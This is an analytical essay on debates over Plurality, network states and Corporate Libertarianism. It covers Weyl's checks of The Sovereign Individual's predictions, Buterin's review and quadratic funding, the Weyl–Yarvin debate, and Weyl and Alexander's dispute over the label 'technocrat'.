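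The dates don't support their case either. American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, before most of the policies that might explain it. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. Exit technologies such as Bitcoin, which arrived in 2009, can't have caused a slump that began more than thirty years earlier.

Weyl and Tang could reply that they are blaming an idea rather than a technology, but many supporters of deregulation simply expected competition to lower prices. If their policies went badly, that is evidence against a different proposal from Corporate Libertarianism.

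Weyl and Tang also sort inventions in a way that makes their rivals' record look worse. They credit neither camp with the personal computer, the internet or the smartphone because, they argue, these helped people create and connect instead of replacing people or helping them escape. Public money built the early internet, but private firms brought it to most homes and developed the smartphone, both during the decades when Weyl and Tang say Libertarianism dominated policy.

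### What happened to the predictions

Weyl (2022) criticizes *The Sovereign Individual* more directly in *Sovereign Nonsense*. Davidson and Rees-Mogg claimed that the world they described was coming whether or not anyone wanted it, so Weyl put most of his moral objections aside and checked their predictions. He had once belonged to the book's milieu, Silicon Valley's circle of Ayn Rand enthusiasts, and he thought the book mostly repeated what they already believed.

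Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected Canada, Belgium and Italy to break up, but all three countries are still intact. The prediction was plausible in 1997, since Quebec had voted to stay in Canada by only about one percentage point two years earlier. Weyl notes that Italy's Northern League, which was supposed to lead the north out of the country, dropped its northern emphasis and became a national party.

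They also expected governments to lose most of their power to tax, keeping only taxes on consumption and flat charges per person. Weyl found that government revenue had hardly changed as a share of national income. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes averaged about 34 per cent of GDP in 2024, slightly more than when the book came out. Weyl also looked at how far taxes and benefits reduce inequality in 24 rich countries and saw no general trend since 2005. This fits badly with *Plurality*'s claim that Libertarianism has dominated policy for half a century. He also cited a new global minimum tax on companies, but the countries behind it weakened it in January 2026 by agreeing to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

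Admirers most often cite the prediction of "digital gold". Weyl gives it some credit because digital currencies do exist, but Davidson and Rees-Mogg imagined digital receipts for actual bars of gold. They also thought that at least one party to every transaction would probably be using money that wasn't legal tender for them. Weyl put all blockchain transactions at between $1 billion and $15 billion a day, compared with roughly $1 trillion a day for foreign exchange involving the dollar. The comparison is loose, since both figures consist largely of trading rather than people buying things.

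Most crypto payments now use stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The consultancy McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated that stablecoins carried about $390 billion of payments in 2025, excluding trading and automated transfers. That was about 0.02 per cent of payments worldwide.

Stablecoins weaken one of Weyl's points. He wrote that digital money was moving away from any link to underlying assets, but the companies behind the largest stablecoins hold reserves and promise to redeem their tokens. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right that people would want digital claims on underlying assets. However, the reserves are largely US government debt, so people who hold these tokens are indirectly lending to a state that Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected to run out of money.

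Weyl is less reliable when he corrects the book's facts. Davidson and Rees-Mogg praised Alberto Fujimori, the Peruvian president who shut down his country's congress, and said that Peru's economy then grew by 12.9 per cent in 1994, the fastest rate in the world. Weyl ranks Peru ninth, but he puts it behind Lithuania, whose economy was still shrinking after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Fujimori shut down the congress in April 1992, but Weyl dates the coup to 1994 and quotes the book dating it to 1993. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected other legislatures to be shut down too, and Weyl replies that Latin America has arguably had no successful coup since. But the Honduran army removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009, and the government elected in the aftermath created the zones that made Próspera possible.

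Weyl makes similar mistakes elsewhere. He says that Canada's debt has never exceeded its GDP, but by the International Monetary Fund's measure of gross debt it did in 2020. He also dismisses the book's figure of 90 million Americans with very poor literacy. That figure came from a government survey, which put about 90 million adults in the lowest two of five levels, although most of them could do far more than the book implied. The main predictions still failed by a wide margin, but Weyl's figures are worth checking before repeating them.

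Someone can accept that the forecast failed and that governments still collect taxes perfectly well, yet still want a place with lower ones. They can no longer claim that the change is inevitable, or use that claim as an excuse for not arguing the case with people who would be worse off. Weyl recognizes this when he calls the book more a manifesto than a prophecy. But he also compares it to *Das Kapital* and *Mein Kampf*, and says that anyone considering an alliance with its followers should think of them much as they would of open totalitarians. That is far too strong for a group that includes people who mainly want to pay less tax.

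### Who can leave, and what they can take

Srinivasan's plan doesn't depend on the predictions of 1997, so it has to be answered separately. In *We need network societies, not network states*, Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter call his outlook "exitocracy" and argue that the exit it offers is unequal. (Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group on technology and democracy, and Anne-Marie Slaughter runs the think tank New America.) Srinivasan insists on an absolute right to leave existing countries, but members of a network state would place assets under the control of a founder, who could freeze them as a punishment.

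Srinivasan's text largely supports this reading. He gives the founder and a team of engineers "root access", the highest level of control over a computer system, so that they can flip digital switches to keep order. He complains that the American and Chinese governments can watch people, ban them from services and freeze their money, but grants that every legitimate state will need such power. He thinks his version would be acceptable because members have agreed to it and anyone can leave "at any time".

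He offers two safeguards. Members keep their private keys, the secret codes that control their crypto, so the founder can reach only what they have handed over. And a founder who behaves badly will lose members to rival societies. The first safeguard does protect what members keep in their own wallets, so Siddarth and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the founder could seize any of a member's assets. Suppose a member keeps $50,000 in her own Bitcoin wallet, has paid a $5,000 deposit and lives in one of the society's flats. If she falls out with the founder, she can take the $50,000 with her, but the founder could freeze the deposit and lock her out of the flat.

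The second safeguard works slowly and protects future members better than present ones. Srinivasan asks what happens if someone withdraws consent just before a decision that will go against them. He answers that a person consents by signing the social smart contract, but this doesn't settle whether they can still get their deposit back. He compares signing to leaving money with a centralised crypto exchange. In November 2022, four months after his book was published, customers of FTX, one of the largest such exchanges, couldn't withdraw their money because the company had spent billions of dollars of it.

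Existing countries also freeze assets and make leaving expensive. The United States, for instance, taxes some wealthy citizens when they give up their citizenship. But people there can usually challenge the government in a court it doesn't control, and later vote it out. Srinivasan's societies could adopt similar protections, but he doesn't require them, because he expects competition between founders to protect members.

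Siddarth and colleagues also doubt that many people could use this kind of exit. They rule out religious believers, people with strong ties to a place or a nation, and people who can't afford property, and conclude that at most 1 per cent of the world's population remains. They give no data for this figure, and they are wrong about believers, since one of Srinivasan's examples is a community founded on a traditional religion. Their worry about money is more serious, because members have to crowdfund the buildings. If the people who can afford this also stop paying for schools and roads at home, their neighbours will have to pay more or accept worse services without being asked for their consent.

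## How have people in crypto and AI responded?

Vitalik Buterin built his career in crypto, but he agrees with Weyl and Tang that the right to leave isn't enough. His August 2024 review of *Plurality* is the most detailed response to the scheme from inside the industry. He is not a neutral reviewer, though. He endorsed the book, contributed to it, including one of its physics examples, and discussed the review with Weyl and Tang. He and Weyl had also helped invent a funding method that the book promotes, and Weyl's 2022 essay listed a piece by Buterin among the canonical texts of Digital Democracy. Buterin's agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the rest of crypto thinks, and his criticisms deserve more attention than his praise.

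### Why crypto needs more than exit

Buterin argues that the ideology that maintains crypto must "transcend the ideology that created it". The industry grew out of the cypherpunks, programmers who used cryptography to protect people from governments and corporations. They built tools such as encrypted messaging, which help people get round rules they never agreed to. But a blockchain has to last for years and keep changing, so its users need a way to make rules for themselves. They also depend on mathematical research and open-source software, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. Buterin came to this view partly through his work on Ethereum. He began that work hoping to find a provably optimal way to govern the network, and five years later he had worked out why no such method can exist.

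He summarises the three camps much as Weyl does, with Próspera and network states as examples of Libertarianism. But he also brings out a fourth position, democracy as it works now. In his account, Weyl fears it will stagnate and lose ground to Libertarianism and Technocracy.

Buterin sees two gaps in the liberal case for exit made by Nozick, Hanson and Alexander. First, groups that live apart in peace don't automatically benefit from one another, so someone has to build institutions that span them. Second, each person belongs to several groups at once, as Simmel argued, so few people fit neatly into a single community.

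One of Buterin's examples is lab-grown meat, which Florida banned in 2024 with support from some self-described libertarians. Buterin thinks Srinivasan would look for a way to give fans of the new meat one city and traditionalists another, while Weyl and Tang would want both groups to eat as they like in the same society and cooperate on everything else. Buterin opposes the ban, but he takes seriously one argument for it, that once a new product becomes normal, society reorganises around it and refusing it gets harder. Sweden's central bank, for example, worries that people who want to pay in cash will struggle to do so. This is a problem for anyone who relies on individual choice, including supporters of Plurality.

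Volunteers in Taiwan practice a milder form of exit by building alternative versions of government websites, which visitors can reach by changing an "o" in the address to a zero. Some versions became so popular that ministries adopted the volunteers' code. Srinivasan had hoped in 2013 that governments would copy whatever worked elsewhere, and Taiwan's did so without anyone having to leave.

### Filters that users can switch off

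Buterin's best example concerns phone scams. In May 2024 Google announced that Android phones would analyse calls as they happened and warn people who seemed to be talking to a scammer. The analysis happens on the phone, so Google doesn't receive the conversation. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, still objected. On Buterin's reading, she feared that the software could later be used to detect things other than scams.

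Weyl prefers a Taiwanese app called Message Checker, which has separate filters for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Users choose which ones to turn on. If the company added a filter that flagged messages about transgender care as dangerous, a user who objected could leave it off and keep the scam protection. Buterin calls this "granular freedom of exit". Because one company currently makes all of Message Checker's filters, he would go further and let many companies and charities offer filters through the phone's operating system.

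A libertarian could accept all of this but might object to what it would take to make Google allow rival filters on Android. Buterin concedes that organisations won't automatically offer this kind of exit, because they often profit from locking customers in. He wants wider institutions that encourage them to offer it. If encouragement failed, the obvious next step would be a rule that companies couldn't opt out of, which is the kind of rule Corporate Libertarians want to escape. The example also works partly because one person's filter has little effect on anyone else, whereas neighbours who disagree about a new road can't each choose whether to have it.

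### Where Buterin disagrees

Buterin finds *Plurality* too modest about technology. Weyl and Tang hope better cooperation at work could raise economic output by 10 per cent and their approach to health could extend life by two decades. Buterin wants a future "10000x better than the present", in which medicine restores people's sight instead of helping them cope with blindness. He recognises that very fast progress could let one group overtake all others, so he proposes funding shared goods democratically and giving people who build something very powerful only partial ownership of it.

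Buterin also notices that Weyl and Tang say a lot about combining perspectives but almost nothing about which perspectives are better. He suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and lose money when they are wrong. By Plurality's standards, these markets are flawed because $1 million from one rich person counts the same as $1 from each of a million people. He would give everybody a small subsidy to bet with.

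Buterin's most damaging criticism is that Plurality can support opposite conclusions. Weyl and Tang want to give extra weight to groups that differ from whatever dominates society. Buterin asks whether that favours billionaires, as a check on a world of similar nation states, or nation states, as a check on a world of similar billionaires. He thinks people will answer according to how they already feel about the two. A Corporate Libertarian would choose the billionaires, so the principle alone does little to distinguish Plurality from Corporate Libertarianism. Buterin concludes that people should use Plurality alongside their existing beliefs.

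### A divided industry

The funding method that Buterin and Weyl invented with the economist Zoë Hitzig is called quadratic funding. It uses a central pot to top up small donations, and it rewards projects that many people support. To find a project's total funding, one takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots together and squares the result:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pot. If one person gives $100, the root is 10 and the project gets $100, with no top-up at all. (Real pots are limited, so organisers usually scale the top-ups down.)

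The formula is ideal in theory if donors act independently. But two people who secretly own a project could give it $1 million each and receive $4 million, and larger donations would bring a larger profit. Buterin's remedy is to limit how much any pair of donors can draw from the pot together. The original version treated donors as unconnected individuals, which resembles the atomism that Weyl now attacks.

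Buterin reports that Ethereum projects already use quadratic funding heavily. Siddarth and colleagues praise such experiments in the same essay that attacks Srinivasan. They single out decentralised autonomous organisations (groups that manage shared money and decisions through code on a blockchain) as a promising way to pay for public goods. Weyl's 2022 table lists blockchains as a favourite Corporate Libertarian technology, but many people who build on them want more collective decision-making.

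Some people in crypto have criticised network states in terms close to Weyl's. Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar who studies blockchains, and Felix Beer run a project called Network Nations. According to the online entry *balaji srinivasan*, they argue that Srinivasan's model reproduces "corporate and libertarian logics" because founders lead it from the top and sell sovereignty to people who can afford it. They want online communities to control particular functions together without claiming territory. An early name for the idea, "Coordi-nation", emerged in reaction to Srinivasan's book at Zuzalu, Buterin's gathering in Montenegro, which was a temporary settlement of the kind exit enthusiasts admire.

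Buterin is more conciliatory. He names network states among the first places to try Plurality's methods, because they need "less dictatorial forms of governance" and better relations with one another and with the places that host them. Network School's troubles in Malaysia suggest that he was right about the need for better relations with hosts.

### Srinivasan's rival map

Srinivasan does not appear to have replied directly to Weyl's label, but he has his own three-way division of the world. In *The Tripolar Moment*, a chapter of *The Network State*, he describes three networks of people, which he calls NYT, CCP and BTC after the *New York Times*, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin. NYT is the American establishment, which he thinks takes its direction from the newspaper, and BTC is the global internet. Each network has its own economy and its own authority on what is true (a newspaper,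 a party or a piece of software).

In *Moral Power, Martial Power, Money Power*, Srinivasan also compares the networks to mid-twentieth-century powers, with NYT as the Soviet Union, CCP as Nazi Germany and BTC as the United States. Weyl has made a similar comparison, with Plurality as liberal democracy. Both men give their own side roughly America's role, which is a reason to be suspicious of both comparisons.

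Srinivasan leaves out voters. If a newspaper directs the American state, elections hardly matter, and it is hard to explain a country such as Taiwan, where citizens have changed how their government works. He also has no pole for AI, a serious omission now that AI companies are among the most powerful organisations in the world. Weyl's scheme handles both better. But it groups China with South Korea, Singapore and the head of OpenAI under Technocracy, so it leaves out rivalry between states, including the conflict between America and China.

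Srinivasan's map also allows for the alliance between crypto investors and American nationalists. His chapter describes a struggle between American regulators and crypto, and he expects coalitions among his networks to shift and overlap. He admits that his map may be wrong, but thinks an imperfect map is still useful if people learn from its errors.

### Weyl debates Yarvin

Weyl debated Yarvin, one of the people he labelled corporate libertarians, in New York on 4 September 2025. The organiser, Open to Debate, published the event as *Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?* (2025). Before the debate, Weyl's organisation, RadicalxChange, said in *Glen Weyl Debates Curtis Yarvin* (2025) that it had long warned about Yarvin and that his ideas had since reached Elon Musk and Vance.

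The fullest written account of the exchange between Yarvin and Weyl is a summary on an internet forum, *USA: Should it become a Monarchy?*. According to the summary, Yarvin argued that any organisation works best under a single leader. His example was the iPhone, which Apple designs in California and factories assemble in China. He described both Apple and China as run like monarchies, and said California's own government could never have produced the phone. Weyl, who works at Microsoft, replied that the company's value had grown about twentyfold after its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spread power more widely. Neither example proves much, since both companies also had very good products to sell.

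Weyl had better evidence on countries than Yarvin did. He said that incomes rise by about 20 per cent in the long run after a country becomes a democracy. This matches a 2019 estimate by Acemoglu and three colleagues, who compared countries that democratised with similar ones that didn't. Yarvin relied on success stories. An audience member's report, The Elysian's *So, America wants a dictator*, lists them as Singapore, Dubai, Hong Kong and China under Deng Xiaoping, and notes that the world has 91 autocracies. Four successes among 91 give little reassurance to people who can't choose which autocracy they will get.

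The comparison with Apple works only if people can leave, and a dictatorship over the whole United States lacks the easy exit that *Patchwork* offered. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander points out that *Patchwork* also had a board that could dismiss a bad ruler. He accuses Yarvin of giving up his earlier safeguards to support Trump.

Yarvin also told the audience that the rule of law is out of date, because judges who can overrule a ruler create a second power within the state. This is hard to reconcile with Corporate Libertarianism, which relies on secure property and enforceable contracts, since a ruler above the law can break any contract.

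According to the forum summary, Weyl quoted Yarvin's idea of solitary confinement for people on welfare, and Yarvin defended it as a way to rescue people from bad conditions. The idea goes back to *Patchwork*, where Yarvin wondered what a profit-seeking territory should do with residents who bring in no money. Exit helps these residents least, since no other for-profit territory has a reason to admit them.

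### Are people in AI technocrats?

Weyl places most prominent people in AI in the opposite camp, Synthetic Technocracy. In 2022 he named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a leading Synthetic Technocrat, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute to study the dangers of advanced AI. Weyl didn't name the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but he included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) among the camp's canonical texts.

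These people all think machines may come to outperform humans at most tasks, but they disagree sharply about what to do. Altman is trying to build such machines, while Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban on training the largest AI systems. Weyl wrote that Technocrats want to reach advanced AI quickly and regard its dangers as technical problems, which doesn't describe Yudkowsky. *Plurality*'s later definition fits him better because it includes strong central limits on AI, but it also includes a universal basic income, which Altman advocates.

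Alexander, another of Weyl's leading Technocrats, had objected to the word a year before Weyl published the list. Weyl's essay "Why I Am Not A Technocrat" had criticised effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good, and the rationalists, a community around Yudkowsky's and Alexander's writing that tries to reason more carefully. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that people use "technocrat" only for someone they are criticising, and that those who like the same policies call them "evidence-based".

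Weyl had defined technocracy as government by experts with formal training in methods for improving society. Alexander answered that the standard examples of its failures don't fit. Robert Moses, who built highways through New York, had no training in city planning, and nobody tested Brasília against a second city built another way. If the word covers every plan officials impose from above, it also covers compulsory vaccination and the court-ordered desegregation of American schools, which Alexander considers successes.

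Alexander thought Weyl had merged separate questions, such as whether experts or the public should decide and whether a fixed rule or human judgement should settle a case. He defended fixed rules because they limit bias. A formula that divides a state into compact voting districts may favour one party slightly, but party officials who draw the boundaries by hand can favour it far more.

Two of his readers responded to this example in the comments. One, who had experimented with districting software, observed that somebody still has to decide whether to count children, prisoners and non-citizens. Another, who had written such software for the Florida Senate, reported that even a loosely worded compactness rule had obstructed politicians who wanted to rig the map. Both can be right, since a rule can contain political choices and still restrain the people who apply it.

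In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that his knowledge of the rationalists was limited and in places wrong, and he hoped they weren't as he had described them. He also said that the essay was partly self-criticism, since he designs auctions and voting rules for a living. But he pointed out that desegregation followed decades of activism by ordinary people, and he maintained his main concern that experts often refuse to justify themselves in terms outsiders accept.

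Alexander, too, conceded in his Astral Codex Ten reply that he had been unfair about Weyl's choice of examples. He did not accept the point about activism, arguing that Soviet communism had also begun with a popular movement. He still worried that Weyl could apply such a vague word to any scientist or rationalist he disliked and withhold it from the ones he liked.

Weyl and Alexander also disagreed about Tang. Weyl said Tang had spent time in the rationalist movement and been repelled by it. Alexander had never come across Tang there. He described the movement as a few hundred people who sometimes sing together, and noted that Tang seemed to have been in California around 2000, before it existed. If Alexander is right, Weyl had used the name of a small group for Silicon Valley's culture in general, much as he and Tang later stretched "Libertarianism" to cover half a century of tax cuts.

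Alexander began his first post with "I am not defending technocracy," but the following year Weyl listed him among the leading Technocrats.
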